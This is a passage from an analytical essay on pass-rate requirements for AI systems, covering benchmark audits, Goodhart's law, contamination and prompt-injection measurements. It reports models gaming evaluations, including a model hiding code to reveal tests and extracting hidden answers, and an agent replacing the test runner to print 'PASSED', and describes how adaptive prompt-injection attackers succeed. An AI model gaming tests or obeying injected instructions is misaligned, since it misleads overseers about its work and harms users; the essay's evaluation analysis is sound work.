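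The Act thus requires a threshold when someone has stated an intended purpose, and otherwise only an evaluation. This fits the argument that no single statistical requirement can cover every use of a general-purpose model. A company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model will need its own accuracy figures, because the model developer's evaluation under Article 55 does not have to measure performance at recruitment.

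In the United States, NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations is voluntary. An evaluator who follows it would state whether a score refers to the benchmark's fixed questions or to the wider population of questions, and report a suitable margin of error. The guidance sets no minimum score, so the evaluator would have to find the acceptable failure rate elsewhere.

### A purchasing rule with a number

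Virginia has written a pass rate into a purchasing rule, though for face recognition, not language models. Section 15.2-1723.2 of the Code of Virginia, passed in 2022, governs the systems that local police may use. The state's purchasing division may approve a system only if NIST has evaluated it in a named test programme. The algorithm must have achieved at least 98% true positives on one or more NIST datasets "relevant to the application", with minimal differences between demographic groups.

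An independent body runs the test, and a vendor can find out before bidding whether its product qualifies. But the 98% requirement measures only how often the system finds the people it should. A system that declared every face a match would meet it, and a false match can lead police to the wrong person. NIST's tests measure false matches, but the rule sets no limit on them. Because a product needs to pass on only one relevant dataset, a vendor could rely on the one where its product did best, even if the police mostly work with poorer images.

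Rules for buying general-purpose models tend to describe the qualities a model must have, without setting a pass rate. A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but it names no benchmark or minimum score. Vendors may show openness about a model's ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as evaluations, so a pass rate can support a bid without being a condition of the contract.

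### The missing limits and confidence levels

The table sets these documents against the parts of a distribution-relative requirement. "Not stated" refers to the passages and reports described above.

| Document | Distribution | Failure | Grader | Limit | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, challenging prompts for Astra | Difficult cases from production data | Response or action that breaks policy | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
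| OpenAI, simulated coding tasks for Astra | 54,218 past tasks from employees | Action that a user would strongly object to | Automated monitor | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, harmful requests for Haiku 5.5 | Requests on listed sensitive subjects | Harmful response | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Intended purpose of the system | Provider defines it | Not stated | Provider sets it in advance | Not stated |
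| AI Act, Article 55 | Not stated | Systemic risks, in general terms | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| NIST guidance | Fixed questions or a wider population | Benchmark defines it | Benchmark defines it | Not stated | Error margins, but no set level |
| Virginia's face recognition rule | One or more relevant NIST datasets | Missed match | NIST | 98% true positives | Not stated |

Of these documents, only Virginia's rule sets a numerical limit, and none requires a particular level of confidence. Virginia's rule would therefore treat 49 correct matches out of 50 the same as 49,000 out of 50,000. The distribution column has more entries, but most describe where the test cases came from or what the system is for. Only OpenAI's coding tasks are claimed to resemble how a particular group uses the system.

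The grader column also has gaps, and these matter more as scores approach 100%. If a model's true rate of harmful responses is 0.1% and the grader wrongly marks 0.3% of acceptable responses as harmful, most of the recorded failures will be the grader's mistakes.

### The case for using scores only to compare

Developers can reply that they never offered these scores as guarantees. OpenAI writes that it includes figures for earlier models to show relative performance, and says of several test sets that the error rates do not describe ordinary use. On this view, the tests help engineers notice when a new version has become worse at something, much as a software company reruns old tests after every change. For example, OpenAI checks that jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) found in earlier rounds of testing no longer work.

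Using difficult prompts for this purpose is statistically sound. If one model fails on one request in 100,000 and another fails on two, a representative sample of 10,000 requests will probably contain no failures by either. A set of hard cases can reveal the difference with far fewer prompts, and the engineers can study each failure.

The defence is weaker when a developer uses the comparison to justify a release. After reporting that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, OpenAI wrote that it was still confident in deploying the model because Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI was using improvement over the previous model in place of a limit on the failure rate. Improvement would be enough if Sol's failure rate had been acceptable and people used Astra for the same things, but OpenAI's tests do not establish either point.

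A model with a lower failure rate can also produce more failures in total if people use it more. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra had 34 serious flags and Sol had 73. If employees gave Astra three times as many tasks of the same kind because it performed better, its expected number of flags would rise to 102.

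## Audits of benchmarks whose scores became targets

When companies use a pass rate to help choose which model to release, or governments use it to help choose which to buy, developers have a reason to raise it whether or not the model becomes more useful. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law, as it is usually stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

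### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. The paper starts with a goal $G$, such as programming skill, which people cannot observe directly, and a measure $M$, such as a benchmark score, which they use instead.

*Regressional* failure comes from random error. If $M$ equals $G$ plus noise, the model with the highest score is probably good but probably also lucky. When skill and noise both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a model's skill from a score $m$ is

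$$E[G \mid M=m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(m-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $\sigma_G$ is the spread of true skill between models and $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the noise. If these spreads are 3 points and 2 points, a model that scores 6 points above average is really only about 4 points above it.

*Extremal* failure occurs when a measure that works in its usual range stops working at extreme values. When models solve 30% of a coding benchmark, most failures may reflect a lack of skill. Near the maximum score, most failures may come from faulty tests, so a higher score shows only that a model is better at guessing what those tests expect.

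In *causal* failure, someone raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. One example is *contamination*, in which a model trained on a benchmark's answers scores higher without being more capable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives another example. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automated grader may learn to reward length, and a model trained to score well with that grader will write longer answers that are no better.

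*Adversarial* failure involves someone whose goal differs from that of the people using the measure. A developer might test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, or an agent might search for the hidden answers instead of doing the task.

These mechanisms often occur together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that Goodhart's original law was not about regressional error. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. For example, adding tasks to a benchmark reduces random error but does nothing about leaked answers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from pursuing a measure too hard depends on how often the measure differs greatly from the goal. If large discrepancies are common enough, further optimisation can make the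 true outcome worse.

### Publishing the best of ten results

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each of which would pass 70% of tasks in the long run, and tests each on 500 tasks. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205,$$

or about 2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. Publishing only the best result therefore adds about 3 points, although no variant is better than the others.

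The gain is smaller if the variants' errors are correlated. Variants of one model that take the same 500 tasks will tend to fail on the same ones. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the expected gain halves to about 1.6 points.

Selection also weakens a formal requirement. If a developer tests ten variants at 95% confidence, all of them exceed the failure-rate limit, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. Keeping the overall chance at 5% would mean testing each variant at about 99.5% confidence. For a failure-rate limit of 1%, that raises the number of failure-free tests from 299 to 525 per variant. A buyer can make this correction only if the developer discloses how many variants it tried.

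### Selective submission to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of direct comparisons.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of 2 million comparisons on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models that providers were testing privately. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. A provider could test several variants and publish only the score of the one it chose to release.

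The researchers report inconsistent figures from their simulation of this strategy, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Their experiment on the live site is more informative. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which enters models on the site.

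Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It also said that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. Arena added that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024.

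The overlap shows that the two copies' scores are consistent with equal quality, but a provider that chooses the higher score still benefits from the noise. The margins, roughly 21 points either way, imply a standard error of about 11 points. If each copy received a similar number of votes, choosing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 would add about 22. As Arena argues, fresh votes would remove this advantage. It promised that when more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release.

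Fresh votes do not remove the advantage a company gains by choosing the variant that best suits the site's voters, who may not want the same things as a bank's customers. Simon Willison, a blogger, wrote after an earlier reply from Arena that letting companies retract the scores of their other variants encourages them to game the system. It also hides useful information about how well their models usually perform.

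Singh and colleagues also found a possible causal failure. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, which can be used for training. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in one model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result does not show that human voters would prefer the trained model.

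### Faulty tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench problem is a bug report or feature request from an open-source project, which a model must address by changing the code. The change is checked with hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. In 2024, software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of these problems and kept 500, which OpenAI published as SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified score became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

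Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, when the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. One test, for instance, loads a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description omitted.

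OpenAI selected problems that its model found hard, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, so there was little room for real progress above 80.9%.

OpenAI also suspected contamination after GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model correctly recalled which later version of the software had introduced a setting that the tests required. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each problem, varying its approach to draw out anything they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

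These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and OpenAI does not show that memory explains the result on every one.

Other audits found the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write subtly wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing solutions from 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

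The stronger tests could also have been too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to details of the original fix, which they revised or removed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies, which found that 7.8% and 12.75% of passing solutions were wrong. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the second study also found that 31.08% of one system's apparent successes had passed weak tests. The studies examined different systems and used different checks, so the figures are not directly comparable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also points out that even a corrected score may be too high, because the added tests can still miss wrong solutions. However, the score may be too low where the original tests reject correct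 solutions.

### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the software had not flagged.

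A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks passes 587. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. OpenAI counted a task as broken if its tests were too weak to catch an incomplete solution, which explains some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the instructions omitted.

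Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. This is far more than OpenAI's estimate of about 220, partly because the 480 include 228 tasks whose main repair was to the grading software or a note about the test environment. For each repaired instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new wording. The team also blocked agents' internet access and graded each solution on a fresh copy of the project. Previously, an agent could get full marks by replacing the program that ran the tests with one that printed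 "PASSED", without touching the project's code.

### Errors in a private mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, keeps nearly all its questions private, which protects them from contamination but does not prevent errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the June update found errors in 42% of the problems, corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

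Correcting FrontierMath's errors raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's announcement, reposted in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The original benchmark was therefore still useful for comparing models. It would have been much less useful for enforcing a minimum score, because even a model that solved every problem correctly would lose points wherever the reference answer was wrong.

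### A model that exploits the measurement

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human would need. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

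The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding faults in the test. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which makes the interval so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its judgment that the model was not far beyond others was based partly on benchmark results OpenAI shared.

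The confidence intervals do not account for the choice between the three treatments, which depends on what counts as failure. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured rate may not apply to the same model in another service. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even an accurate score may not describe their behaviour in use.

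### What the remedies cost

For a language model, the equivalent of SMIRK's separate verification data is a private test set. Contamination is a growing reason to use one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which have not yet gone through later stages of training, could reproduce complete questions and answers from public tests. This affected results across 20 benchmarks.

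Private questions are expensive because experts have to write and check them. OpenAI calls the approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Keeping questions private also makes it harder for outsiders to notice errors. Some developers may also see questions that others cannot, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Evaluators can also replace questions regularly. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a dataset whose creator kept it private until publication, and warns that such a benchmark may become partly contaminated within a few months. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in the score is hard to interpret unless evaluators also run older models on the new set. Maintaining a benchmark also takes time. Reviewing the flagged tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2 took 23 engineers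 404 hours.

As models improve, fewer tasks distinguish between them. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the best system passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks, so Dan and colleagues also report a hard subset where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. The subset has only 51 tasks, so a score of 88% on it has a standard error of about 4.6 points, compared with 1.3 points for the same score on the full set.

Independent testers can stop a developer from choosing which results to publish only if they control publication. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. OpenAI did not change the conclusions, but METR acknowledges that the company could have legally blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Testers with a stronger right to publish might receive less access, unless a law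 or contract required developers to provide it.

### How much of a gain was real

An audit can show that a benchmark has faulty tests or leaked answers without showing how much either raised a score. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M (2026) estimates that contamination added 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject category, to scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. This is one researcher's estimate, based on 513 questions and older models.

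*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives models no credit for leaked questions, which lowers some scores substantially and changes the ranking. This correction can be too harsh. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's questions have leaked, and a model answers all of those correctly but only 70% of the rest. Its score is 76%, which falls to 56% with no credit for leaked questions. But if the leaked questions are no harder than the others, the model could probably have answered about 70% of them without having seen the answers, giving it an overall score of about 70%.

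Dan and colleagues tested this more directly. One leading model copied solutions from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model still passed 237 of these tasks, or about two-thirds. The other 114 make up nearly 16% of the benchmark, although some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Blocking GitHub also does not remove anything the model memorised during training.

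It is still unclear how much of the 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro came from better programming. The 99.4% score on the repaired version does not show how much, because the repairs removed 89 tasks and clarified others. The model that achieved it may also be more capable than the one that scored 80.3%. To find out, evaluators would have to run the earlier and later models on the same repaired tasks without internet access, and again on comparable tasks written after both models had finished training.

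## Experiments with users who try to cause failure

Unlike a benchmark with fixed tasks, an attacker can study each response and change the next input, so the chance of a failure depends on the attacker's skill and persistence. SMIRK's developers left deliberate attacks out of their safety case. The company with the billing assistant and the web agent cannot do the same, because customers may try to talk the assistant into breaking its rules, and anyone can write a page that the web agent will read.

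Most of the published measurements concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in content that an agent processes, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction as if its user had given it.

### Average and worst-case limits

A distribution-relative requirement limits the average failure rate, so that $\sum_x P(x)\,F(x) \le \varepsilon$. A worst-case requirement instead limits the highest failure probability that an attacker can reach:

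$$\max_{x \in A_B} F(x) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $A_B$ is the set of inputs that an attacker can produce within a budget $B$, such as a number of attempts, hours of work or amount of computing power. If the budget allows several attempts, $x$ is the whole series of attempts and $F(x)$ is the probability that at least one succeeds.

A system that meets the worst-case limit also meets the average limit for any distribution over the same inputs, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The reverse does not hold. No single term in the sum can be larger than the total, so an average failure rate of $p$ guarantees only that

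$$F(x) \le \frac{p}{P(x)}.$$

Suppose the average failure rate is 0.1%. An input that makes up 1% of demands can then fail at most 10% of the time. For an input that makes up one in a billion demands, the formula gives an upper limit of a million, which is no constraint because a probability cannot exceed 1. Attackers can use messages that ordinary users would almost never write, so a low average does not limit how often those messages work. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues do not measure this either, because they estimate the worst of many queries drawn at random.

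A language model cannot meet a worst-case requirement that sets no limit on the number of attempts. Models generate text partly at random, and in most settings even a harmless prompt has some tiny probability $p$ of producing a harmful response. After $k$ independent attempts, the probability of at least one harmful response is $1-(1-p)^k$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows. If $p$ is one in a million, three million attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Testers could not check such a requirement either, because they cannot try every message, and any untried message might cause a failure every time. The exception is a failure that the system has no means of producing. For example, the billing assistant cannot change an account, whatever anyone writes to it.

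Security specialists mostly agree that no current model is completely protected against prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, takes it as known that these attacks cannot be prevented in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking them in specific cases. A reader replied that the paper behind this claim concerns jailbreaks, and that a model with a different architecture might be better at separating trusted from untrusted text. Future models may be better at this, but buyers have to set limits for the current ones.

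### Why ten attempts are not ten times as dangerous

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred.

News accounts disagree about the setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that these figures come from coding environments and an attacker that adapts. But in its system card for the model, Anthropic uses the attempt counts of 1, 10 and 100 for a tool-use test by the security firm Gray Swan. That test consists of attacks that people had already developed and that worked on several models. Anthropic's coding results are much lower, at 0.3% for 1 attempt and 10.0% for 200 when the model reasons at length before answering. The card covers two versions of the tool-use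 test, one with hidden instructions only and one that adds jailbreaks and other direct attacks by the user. The Decoder does not say which version it is quoting.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates are lower because scenarios differ. With $m$ scenarios, and a success probability of $p_i$ per attempt in scenario $i$, the average success rate within $k$ attempts is

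$$S(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Once an attacker has succeeded in a weak scenario, further successes there do not raise $S(k)$. In the remaining scenarios, attacks succeed less often. The table compares the published figures with two made-up sets of scenarios. In set A, attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of scenarios and never in the rest. In set B, they succeed 7.8% of the time in 60% of scenarios and 0.08% of the time in the rest.

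| Attempts | Published | Every attempt at 4.7% | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | not measured | nearly 100% | 63% | 82% |

Both sets closely match the published figures, but they imply different success rates for 1,000 attempts. A limit on the attack success rate therefore has to specify the number of attempts, and testers cannot convert a result for one number of attempts to another unless they know the rate in each scenario. Opus 4.5 would meet a 5% limit for one attempt but far exceed it for ten. An average over scenarios also understates the danger if attackers can choose where to attack. Someone who picked only the weak scenarios in set A would succeed 54% of the time within ten attempts.

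Later results show how strongly successful attacks can cluster. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen. An automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of all attempts. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

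Fourteen scenarios are also too few to support a strict limit on the share of tasks that an attacker can break. Even if testers had picked them at random from all computer tasks, one broken scenario out of 14 would show only that the share is below about 30%, at 95% confidence. The 2,800 attempts do not lower that limit, because they were all made on the same 14 scenarios.

### Fixed attack sets

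Anthropic stopped using Gray Swan's older test because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. The replacement, built with government institutes and other developers, had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in July. On this set, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%, although Anthropic notes that other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards switched on. The drop from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 on the older test to 0.2% for Opus 5 on the new one doesn't measure progress, because the tests use different attacks.

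Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. It cites Nasr and colleagues, who found in 2025 that defences with near-zero attack success rates on fixed sets failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Changing the fixed set of attacks can change the result too. By September, Gray Swan had expanded the set to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the rates for Opus 5 on the new set were 0.4% for one attempt, twice the July figure, and 4.8% within 15 attempts, more than twice the July figure. A company that required a rate below 3% within 15 attempts would have accepted Opus 5 in July and rejected it in September.

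New attacks may not explain the whole increase. In September, Anthropic ran the models with filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, which pass some requests to an older model. Gray Swan also collects attacks through competitions, and a model that contestants practised on tends to do worse than one they never saw. Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparison. The attack success rate on a fixed set is still an average over a distribution, but that distribution consists of attacks that worked on earlier models.

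### Attackers who adapt

Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its results. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models and then used it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. In September, it introduced a version of Shade that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning:

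| Test on Opus 5 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| July, earlier attacker | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| September, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker, with extra checks | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The July and September rows are not directly comparable because the September tests include the filters that pass requests to an older model. In the September test with the earlier attacker, the older model handled 57% of the requests that received a valid response. But both September tests without extra checks used these filters, and the attacker's success rate rose from under 3% to over 90% when the attacker improved.

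Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive because the attacker practises on the same scenarios in which it will be tested. A real attacker usually does not know the details of the target and risks detection with each attempt, so the 90.93% rate is a poor forecast of how often attacks will succeed in ordinary use. The result does show that the earlier 0.56% was not close to the highest rate an attacker could reach. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker for its main coding test in future.

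A better attacker can also reverse the ranking of two models. The earlier attacker, in September, succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. The stronger one succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. It failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, and its successes against Fable 5.1 were all on requests that a filter had passed to the older Opus 4.8. The filter was a safeguard against one failure but exposed users to another, which testers would have missed if they had tested Fable 5.1 on its own.

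Users who attack a model directly can also benefit from persistence. Promptfoo, which tests AI systems, found that jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations, according to VentureBeat. A limit that treated each message as a separate demand would miss most of that risk.

Three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its card. Anthropic also warned that Opus 5.5 was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

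### Rates for different products

The success rate of attacks also depends on how an agent interacts with the world. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding test with up to 200 attempts. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. Opus 4.5 had resisted every attempt in the equivalent test. Part of this apparent decline may reflect a harder test, because Anthropic had promised to develop stronger attacks after Opus 4.5's perfect score.

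The July results for Opus 5, again with extended reasoning, show the effect of both the setting and the safeguards:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success rate without safeguards | Success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% (13 of 40 scenarios) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

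In the first two settings, the safeguard is a set of software probes that inspect what the agent has read and flag anything that looks like a hidden instruction. The browser test adds a second program that blocks dangerous actions, and Anthropic calls this combination auto mode.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the zero applies only with auto mode on. The result is also weaker evidence than the headline suggests. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, the result would be consistent with attackers breaking up to 2.3% of such scenarios within ten attempts. The attackers also had no chance to adapt to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's September card, which uses 110 browser scenarios, testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to the newer ones.

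Anthropic designed the two layers to act at different points, so an attack has to defeat both. As with the sensors in a car, that does not make their failures statistically independent. An unusual attack could evade the probes and also lead to an action that the second program classifies as harmless. Measuring the whole system avoids assuming independence, but each measurement applies to only one combination of model, setting and safeguards. In an earlier browser test, for example, Anthropic's original safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

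Safeguards may also lower the success rate per attempt without stopping a persistent attacker. With probes on, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in about 18% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with about 90% without them. It still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. The probes would matter much more if the product stopped the attacker after two or three suspicious attempts.

### Limits on attempts and effort

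One compromise between the average and the maximum is to require that an attacker succeed with probability at most $\varepsilon$ within $k$ attempts. The demand is then a *campaign*, meaning one attacker's whole series of attempts in one scenario. If $P(c)$ is the probability of campaign type $c$, and $S_k(c)$ is the probability that it succeeds at least once, the requirement is

$$\sum_c P(c)\,S_k(c) \le \varepsilon.$$

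This requirement is still relative to a distribution, but the distribution is over attackers and scenarios instead of ordinary messages. The attacker may adapt freely within a campaign, just as an agent may choose its own steps within a task.

The sample-size formula also applies to campaigns. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of campaigns succeed, testers need 299 independent campaigns without a success. At 100 attempts each, that is 29,900 attempts. Running the same number of attempts in a handful of scenarios would cost about the same but provide much weaker evidence, because most kinds of campaign would remain untested.

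Choosing $P(c)$ is harder. Attackers respond to published tests and share what works, so a sample of last year's campaigns may not represent next year's. Testers can instead name a reference attacker, such as a particular version of Shade, and require that it rarely succeed. This requirement is precise and repeatable, but testers must revise it whenever a better attacker appears. A cautious company could also test several attackers and apply the limit to the most successful one, much as Zhao suggests using several plausible profiles of ordinary use.

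The number of attempts in these experiments has to match the number attackers can make. A company can suspend a customer's account after ten suspicious messages, although the customer may open another. It has less control over attempts by outsiders. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads the email has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success, even though each person receives only one email.

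A limit could also specify hours of expert effort. VentureBeat reports that more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours trying to find weaknesses in GPT-5, but this figure measures their effort and isn't a limit that the model had to meet. If testers found serious weaknesses at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of finding none in $T$ hours would be $e^{-\lambda T}$. Finding none in 5,000 hours would then give 95% confidence that testers find one less often than about once every 1,700 hours.

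Expert hours are not interchangeable, however. Those testers averaged roughly 12 hours each, and one person who spends a month on a single weakness may find something that hundreds of short attempts would miss. An hour of work with an automated attack tool such as Shade may also achieve far more than an hour without it. Effort-based limits are therefore relative to a population of testers with particular skills and tools. They also apply only to the first discovery, because once somebody publishes a working attack, the next person can use it in minutes.

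### Limits on damage and guarantees from design

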